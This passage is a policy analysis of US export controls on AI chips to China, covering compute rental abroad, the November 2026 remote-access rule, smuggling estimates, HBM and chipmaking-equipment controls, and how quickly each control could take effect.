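This cap is loose at first and tightens later, because it counts every H200 that American customers have received since the launch. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the initial allowance at about 900,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 H200 equivalents that CNAS expected Huawei to produce in 2026. The allowance barely grows once American customers have moved on to newer chips. If a 50 per cent cap covered every type of chip, China could have half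 as much compute as America. With an exponent of 0.75 on compute, a pooled American programme would then progress only about 1.7 times as fast as a pooled Chinese one.

The cap has made no difference so far. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, or 4 per cent of the 900,000, had reached mainland China under the new policy by November. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cites reports that licences allowed up to 75,000 chips per customer. Beijing's preference for domestic chips probably held sales back more than any American limit did, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping.

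### A cap on countries

The Biden administration had tried a broader limit in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes its cap for a middle tier of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. Each could import 790 million TPP of chips between 2025 and 2027:

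790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

A country that adopted matching export controls could get up to twice as much, and American cloud companies that passed a government review could build data centres there outside the cap.

The cap fit the weak form of the claim better than any per-chip limit did, because it counted total compute. But it excluded chips below the performance thresholds, such as the H20, so a country could have built up a large stock of them to run automated AI researchers without using any of its allowance.

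The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, the rule would have treated renting chips to Chinese companies abroad as an indirect violation of the export ban. Its withdrawal left such renting legal.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

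In a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that selling computing capacity through the cloud is not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as the chip stayed outside China and belonged to a company that wasn't Chinese.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have contracts of five to seven years.

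King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper figure, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts chips in China, chips owned by companies with no cloud business and chips in use by the leading American laboratories, which leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent. The upper figure therefore assumes that nobody else rented any. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. She also cites a simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million.

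Cloud companies don't publish this information, and King knows of none that gives it to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't enforce its existing policies properly unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

By August 2026, BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies used chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, an open model that scored nearly as well as the best American ones. Nvidia then set its own limit. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers. The quota limits the Chinese share of a partner's business but not the total amount of compute it can rent to Chinese companies. If the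 quota applies to chips, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, and a partner that doubled its stock could double that number.

### The November 2026 rule

The US government went further a week later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule doesn't declare renting itself to be an export.

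The owner of a data centre also needs a licence to start such a service with chips it already has. Owners that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a cloud company that expects to buy Nvidia's next chips but less so to one that can manage with its existing chips.

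Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks too many chips sent there end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

According to its summary, the rule is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies "to train advanced SI models". (SI, short for super intelligence, is now the US government's official term for AI.) A later passage refers to computing power for "training or running" them. The difference in wording has little practical effect, because the threshold depends on how much compute a data centre provides, not on how the customer uses it. The rule therefore formally covers running AI researchers as well as training models.

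Data centres don't need a licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users. This exemption could become a problem, since a company that rents thousands of chips for recommendations could run automated AI researchers on many of the same chips. That change of use would require a licence, but applying the rule would depend on the data centre noticing the change.

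### What fits below the threshold

In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 0.76 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. With B200s it is 333 chips. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold.

No one could train a frontier model on 760 H100s, because a run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take about 33 years. Less ambitious training is possible. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, only about 2.7 times the threshold.

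The same 760 H200s could hold 95 copies of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, if each copy runs on eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and each copy could work on several texts at once. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers was based on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so 760 would support about 32,000. If each researcher uses 3 to 5 million tokens per day, as 2026 agents seem to need, the number falls to between 3,000 and 5,000. Long inputs would reduce it further, and if expert-level work takes 100 times as much inference, the chips would support only 30 to 50.

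The threshold also does not depend on memory bandwidth. A site just below it could have 760 H200s, with a combined bandwidth of about 3,650 terabytes a second, or 333 B200s, with about 2,660. The older H200s would give a customer 37 per cent more bandwidth for generating text under the same limit.

Experiments fall between training and inference. If the median innovation of 2028 needs about 1,000 H100s, as Barnett's trend implies, a company that could rent only small sites would soon have trouble testing the ideas its AI researchers produced. It could still use those sites to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning.

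### Adding up sites and customers

Whether a Chinese company could rent many small sites depends on whether the rule counts them together. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together.

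According to the law firms, chips are counted per data centre, not per customer. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of 50 unconnected sites would have 35,000 in total, about as much compute as Tencent's deal provides, and no single site would need a licence. This arrangement would be nearly useless for a training run unless the sites had fast connections, which would probably make them count as linked. Copies of an AI researcher, however, can work at separate sites.

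Still, researchers who never share anything repeat one another's work. The more closely the 50 sites worked as one laboratory, with common storage and a system that assigned tasks to whichever site was free, the more they would resemble the rule's definition of linked data centres. It isn't clear whether software that belongs to the customer rather than the data centres would count as a link. The data centres' operators might not know about it. BIS expects them to investigate who owns their customers, but a small data centre in one country has no obvious way to learn what its customer rents in another.

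The two law firms also describe differently how customers are counted. Wiley's note refers to compute provided "to an entity", while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". If the threshold applies to a data centre's Chinese customers combined, ten companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it. If it applies to each customer separately, one large data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence.

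Scattering chips this way would be hard on a large scale. To replace the 670,000 H100-equivalents they probably rent, Chinese companies would need about 880 unconnected sites, each just below the threshold. They would need far fewer if the threshold applies to each customer separately. So the rule probably limits total rented compute substantially, even though its threshold allows a useful number of AI researchers. A rule designed around the weak form of the claim would instead count each customer's total rentals across all providers. Cloud companies would then have to report their customers to a common register, much as sellers of H200s must already name remote users.

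The rule also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because nobody exports them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. Carnegie Endowment researchers think Chinese companies have mostly avoided American data centres because US authorities can more easily monitor activity there.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

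Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents mentioned in indictments and press investigations, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives a median of 530,000. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by their typical sales and gives 700,000.

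Individual cases are also disputed. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for about 111,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of its chips in an audit in late 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Removing this case would reduce the list's total by about 40 per cent, although Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

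Other estimates are similar, but not independent. Grunewald and a colleague at CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) describes some of the evidence, such as 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It calls those data patchy and probably unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst extended the CNAS figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's second method also borrows from CNAS.

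The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher number. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at 1 kilowatt each. The real number of chips is probably lower, because cooling and the rest of each server also use power, but each newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent.

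The 1.5 gigawatts come from the firm's Accelerator Model, a database it sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the figure, and the firm benefits if its data look valuable. The evidence it has made public is weaker. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap shows that many servers passed through other countries, but not that they contained restricted chips. Nanos and colleagues infer the presence of restricted chips from the average price of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, which they consider too high for ordinary servers. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 a chip, $11 billion would buy about 325,000 chips.

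Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar but smaller gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The high and low estimates are also closer than they look, because they cover different periods. In Epoch AI's model, smuggling tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If it continued at the 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by the time SemiAnalysis published its figure. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of any smuggling, a claim that now looks untenable.

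Smuggled chips have the same limitation as small rented sites. Much of the trade that journalists found consisted of orders for a few hundred chips, which is too few for a frontier training run unless one buyer combines many orders, but plenty for running automated AI researchers. Smuggled chips can also cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a laboratory with a fixed budget gets fewer chips even when enforcement fails to stop the trade.

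### The routes together

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production, to the end of 2025 | 1.2 million | not given |
| Smuggling, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Renting abroad, spring 2026 | 670,000 | up to 9 million |

The first figure follows from Epoch AI's comparison of the alleged cases with China's other compute. The three rows add up to about 2.5 million, slightly more than half of it rented or smuggled. Grunewald puts that share at almost half. ChinaTalk analysts got a total of about 2.8 million both by adding up supply and by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need, though their total may not cover exactly the same chips.

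If all these chips served one research programme, and its speed scaled with compute to the power of 0.75, losing every rented chip would slow it by about 21 per cent. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the slowdown to about 43 per cent. But a crackdown on smuggling mostly prevents new deliveries, and the chips already in China keep working. By the same formula, 900,000 H200s would have sped the programme up by about 26 per cent, so using the full January sales cap could have more than made up for losing all the rented compute.

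China's chips are split among several programmes, however, so the effect will vary more from company to company. A ban on renting would have little effect on a company that owns most of its chips. A company that rents four fifths of them would be left with a fifth of its compute, and its automated research would slow by a factor of about 3.3.

### Objections and first effects

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the November rule, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the ministry objected to Washington acting unilaterally. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, according to Chan's Associated Press report, *Chinese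 tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Lawyers for the industry doubt parts of the rule. BIS's powers centre on the movement of goods, and Stanciuc noted in August that it might have no authority to police cloud services. Attaching the licence to the chips avoids some of that difficulty. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up sites. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so both could change. A bill passed by the House of Representatives, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority over remote access. It still needs Senate approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

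The way the government wrote the rule has drawn criticism too. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. A few days before the rule came out, Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions, warned that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

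The first effects seem to go well beyond rentals above the threshold. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reports are second-hand and cover only about two weeks. If they are right, suppliers are holding back even from customers who could probably get a licence, and the chips that Chinese tenants lose may go to those tenants' competitors.

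## Which controls take effect soon enough

Within two weeks of the November rule, a Chinese AI company had dropped a deal to rent chips abroad. A new ban on selling chipmaking machines to China might take four or five years to reduce the compute available to Chinese companies. For people who expect transformative AI within a few years, this delay can matter more than how much compute a control would eventually remove.

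### Is it already too late?

In a 2025 debate on an online forum, a critic of American chip policy argued that the policy would make little difference, however fast AI develops. If AI takes off before 2028, the critic argued, policy will come too late, because new chip factories and power plants take years to build. If AI develops gradually, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, wherever the chips are made.

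Erich Grunewald, who studies export controls, replied that the delay varies widely between controls. A company needs six to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another six to 18 months to develop a model on them. He therefore expected that chip controls adopted in 2025 could start to affect Chinese models in 2027. He expected controls on chipmaking equipment to have their first effects around 2030. Controls on HBM would probably take effect between those dates.

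The critic accepted these dates and conceded that chip export controls would probably matter and that renting chips was a poorer substitute for owning them than they had assumed. But they still thought policy on chip production would come too late. One forecaster Grunewald had cited expected superhuman AI programmers by 2029, and a control that starts to work in 2030 would not help if that forecast is right.

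### Remote access

Ending remote access is the fastest option because it takes away chips that a company is already using. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut off access in real time. A legally required cutoff takes a little longer, since the November rule gives existing services 90 days to get a licence.

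Chinese companies changed their plans sooner than that. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a report in The Information that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in Indonesia. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China.

The rule could also prevent a lot of growth. Chinese companies were forecast in October, before the rule, to rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Huawei will produce this year.

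But the rented chips still exist, and somebody else will use them. Tang and Tran expect that customers who lose cloud access may try to buy chips instead, which could increase smuggling. The reverse seems to have happened already, since Parekh says renting became the more popular route after the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago. Ending remote access will therefore work much better if controls on the chips are also tight.

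### Chip sales and smuggling

Stopping a chip sale has no effect until the buyer would have installed the chips. Grunewald estimates this delay at six to 12 months. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) assume that a Huawei chip is in use in a data centre four months after its sale.

Grunewald's full estimate of 12 to 30 months also includes the time to develop a new model. If new chips are mainly used to run AI researchers, this part of the delay disappears, because a company with a good enough model can run more copies of it, and give them more compute for experiments, as soon as the chips are working. The delay is then 4 to 12 months. This is true of both the strong and the weak form of the claim, but only once the company has a model that can do most of the research. Until then, a shortage of chips mainly slows the development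 of that model.

Badly written rules can add much more time. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department noticed the H800 loophole within a month of its October 2022 rule but took another 11 months to close it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 26 months after the first controls.

The effects of a large chip sale can also last for years. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

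### High-bandwidth memory

The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Huawei is only now running short. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM by then, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, about two years after the control began. Without a stockpile, the delay would be much shorter, since Epoch AI assumes that it takes about five months to get from the start of memory production to a finished AI chip.

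Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much the company still relies on foreign memory:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

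Chips with foreign HBM provide about 42 per cent of the processing performance in this total and 44 per cent of the memory bandwidth. Huawei will have to replace most of that next year. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative, but if 80,000 chips is about right, even stopping all smuggling would remove only a small part of Huawei's output.

China's own HBM production is growing quickly. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a forecast that this will reach 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. The share would be 3.2 per cent if measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running automated AI researchers.

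In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim says the HBM ban probably affects running models more than training them. That makes it one of the better controls for limiting the number of automated AI researchers, provided such systems arrive after the stockpile has run out.

### Chipmaking equipment

The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this, and it has been unable to sell them to China since 2019. Grunewald thinks the effect on Chinese chips was apparent by 2023, about four years later.

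SMIC, which manufactures most of Huawei's processors, has to use ASML's older machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. For the finest circuits, it has to print each layer in several steps, which is slower and ruins more chips. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

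China is trying to build its own machines. In the 2025 debate, Grunewald noted that its main lithography company had not made an advanced "immersion" DUV machine in 23 years. That evidence is now somewhat out of date. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce such machines. The numbers are still tiny, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares a target of five machines a year with ASML's 130. James also reports that China's EUV prototype hasn't made any chips. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt EUV light source, but Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production.

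Chinese companies have also had chips made abroad. Epoch AI reports that Huawei used a shell company in 2024 to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that foreign factories must carry out on their customers. This could stop such purchases much sooner than an equipment ban could reduce production in China.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict immersion DUV machines as well. It would also stop companies from supporting machines already in China and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). A ban on support could work faster than a ban on sales, because SMIC's existing machines need spare parts and repairs. How much faster would depend on SMIC's stock of parts and how well its own engineers can maintain the machines.

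The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The United States could still try to impose the restrictions, but a dispute with the country where ASML is based would probably delay them.

On Grunewald's schedule, a new equipment control would start to reduce chip production after three or four years and affect AI systems one or two years later. The 2025 critic was therefore right that a new control would come too late for transformative AI in 2028. But the 2019 ban on EUV machines is already having an effect. If SMIC had those machines, Huawei could make better processors and probably more of them, and stopping sales of Nvidia chips would matter less.

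### The controls under three timelines

The table compares how much each control could reduce China's usable compute if the United States adopted it in December 2026. The ratings are rough judgements based on the delays above, and they assume reasonable enforcement.

| Control | Delay | Transformative AI in two years | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending remote access | Days to three months | Large effect | Moderate | Small |
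| Stopping chip sales and smuggling | Four to 12 months | Large | Large | Moderate |
| Tightening HBM controls | Five months to two years | Moderate | Large | Moderate |
| Tightening equipment controls | Four to six years | Very small, unless a ban on support works quickly | Small to moderate | Large |

The effect of ending remote access shrinks over time because Chinese companies would have years to replace rented chips with their own. Stopping chip sales remains useful for longer, since for several years China won't be able to produce nearly as many chips as it wants. Over ten years, what matters most is how well Chinese factories can make chips, which depends mainly on equipment.

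### Chips already in place

Export controls can't remove the chips that China already has. DeepSeek, for example, bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls and could keep using them. The United States also can't easily check what happens to chips after they are sold. Tang and Tran think it would be hard to audit H200s once they are in China.

How much this matters depends on the timeline, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast. At the end of 2025, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders, including smuggled chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026, an increase of 47 per cent. The world's stock is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If China got no other chips, it would fall behind that rate of growth by a factor of

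3.3 ÷ 1.47 ≈ 2.2

in a single year. With an exponent of 0.75 on total compute, a pooled Chinese research programme would then progress about 1.8 times more slowly than if its stock had kept pace. After six months, it would progress only about 1.3 times more slowly. Existing chips are therefore a serious objection if transformative AI arrives within months, but a much weaker one if it takes two years.

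This is also a reason to prefer renting to selling, if the United States wants Chinese companies to have some access to American chips. A cloud company can end a rental next month, but a chip sold today will probably still be running when transformative AI arrives.

### Controls and domestic production

Another objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese companies adapt to hardware limits, and cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and DeepSeek's cheap models. Zhang's Global Times report, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), says ASML's finance chief believes the MATCH Act would help China develop competing machines faster. ASML has a strong interest in the outcome because it expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from China.

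Scarcity probably helps Huawei, because it gives companies such as DeepSeek a reason to improve the software for Huawei's chips. But the benefit is limited. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

Selling China more chips might not slow its own chip industry much. Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition for importing foreign ones. Tang and Tran conclude that permission to buy H200s doesn't seem to be changing China's drive for self-sufficiency. The extra chips would mostly give China more compute while its own production grows.

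Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of how far that production has come. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can supply to computers, and Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

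Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028, an increase of about 70 per cent in more than a year. The world's stock of chips would more than triple over the same period.

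Still, Horinger could run a large AI workforce. Under the same assumptions as Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI, 81,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of 3.4 million AI researchers. If each researcher uses 3 to 5 million tokens a day, as 2026 agents seem to, the number falls to about 340,000 to 560,000. The actual number might be somewhat higher, because a 910C has almost as much memory bandwidth as an H100. Controls can keep China's number of automated researchers well below America's, but they can't stop it from being large.

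Huawei's national output supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, more than twice what CNAS had forecast but less than 4 per cent of the 23 million expected from Nvidia. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it already cannot meet demand within China.

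By 2030, a ban on sales to China could be much less important than it is now. In a deliberately optimistic scenario, Epoch AI supposes that China increases its production of HBM wafers 18-fold in four years. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be enough to have this effect even though it is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

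### Can efficiency make up for scarce chips?

Chatham House also argues that AI progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers keep finding more efficient algorithms and cheaper ways to run models. If so, a shortage of chips might not hold China back for long.

Lin and Heim reply that better efficiency lets a company with few chips match an existing model, but also lets a company with many chips build a better one. If two countries both adopt a method that halves the compute each AI researcher needs, both workforces double and the ratio between them stays the same. The country with fewer chips narrows the gap only if it finds methods that the other can't copy, or if extra researchers have stopped being useful.

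RAND also gives a slower rate of progress than MIRI's forecast, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to match the leader's current model, instead of nine months.

Developers often have to run many experiments to find efficient methods, and experiments take compute. If AI systems do this research, a country with fewer chips will probably find fewer efficient methods. Some people argue that scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive. Lin and Heim answer that, if this were the main effect, start-ups with little compute would lead the field, but the leaders have spent enormous amounts on chips. This argument is weaker than the one about experiments, because start-ups also have less money and fewer experienced staff, so the comparison isn't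 a fair test.

The objection is more convincing where a fixed level of ability is enough to cause harm. A model that can help design a weapon remains dangerous even if someone else has a better one. Efficiency gains will eventually let an actor with few chips run such a model, so export controls can delay that but not prevent it.

### The risk of provoking a rival

The critic in the 2025 debate worried that fights over hardware would make the United States and China treat AI as a zero-sum contest. The critic argued that if AI takes off soon, governments' most important task may be to cooperate so that nobody loses control of it. A government that expects to fall far behind might also take more risks with safety, or attack its rival's data centres before the gap becomes too wide.

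This is a serious drawback, and its size is hard to estimate. One reply is that a large lead gives the leading country room to slow down. A company two months ahead may feel it can't spend three months on a safety review, while a company a year ahead can. But this helps only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and competition between American companies could prevent that.

Another reply is that some controls are easy to reverse. If the two governments reached an agreement, the United States could license rentals again, and Chinese companies could be using the chips within days. That makes controls on remote access more useful in negotiations than controls on equipment. Once China has built its own machines, an offer to sell it ASML's will be worth much less. But easily reversed controls also create uncertainty for everyone else. Chatham House complains that Washington's frequent changes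 of policy have already made it hard for suppliers in allied countries to plan.

### When the order changes

If timelines are long, equipment controls rank first instead of last. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it might master EUV by then while America runs short of electricity. Controls on chip sales wouldn't help much then, since China would have plenty of its own chips. Grunewald is more sceptical about Chinese EUV machines and thinks export controls adopted now could affect access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

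The order also changes if the largest training run limits progress. Stopping chip sales then takes 12 to 30 months to have an effect, because the buyer would have needed time to develop a model. It may take longer if China can gather enough chips for one run from its existing stock, as Harithas thinks it can. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim likewise expected the controls to matter more once a run needed millions of chips. HBM controls would become less important, since training depends less on memory bandwidth. Ending remote access would still work quickly, particularly against companies that rent large clusters of Nvidia chips for training.

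If experiments are the limit, the delays hardly change, because new chips can run experiments as soon as they can run AI researchers. But processing performance, where China is further behind, then matters more than memory bandwidth. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, Nvidia ships about 100 times as much processing performance as Huawei can with Chinese HBM, but only about 32 times as much bandwidth. Cutting off Nvidia chips, whether sold, smuggled or rented, would therefore hurt China's experiments more than its ability to run AI researchers.
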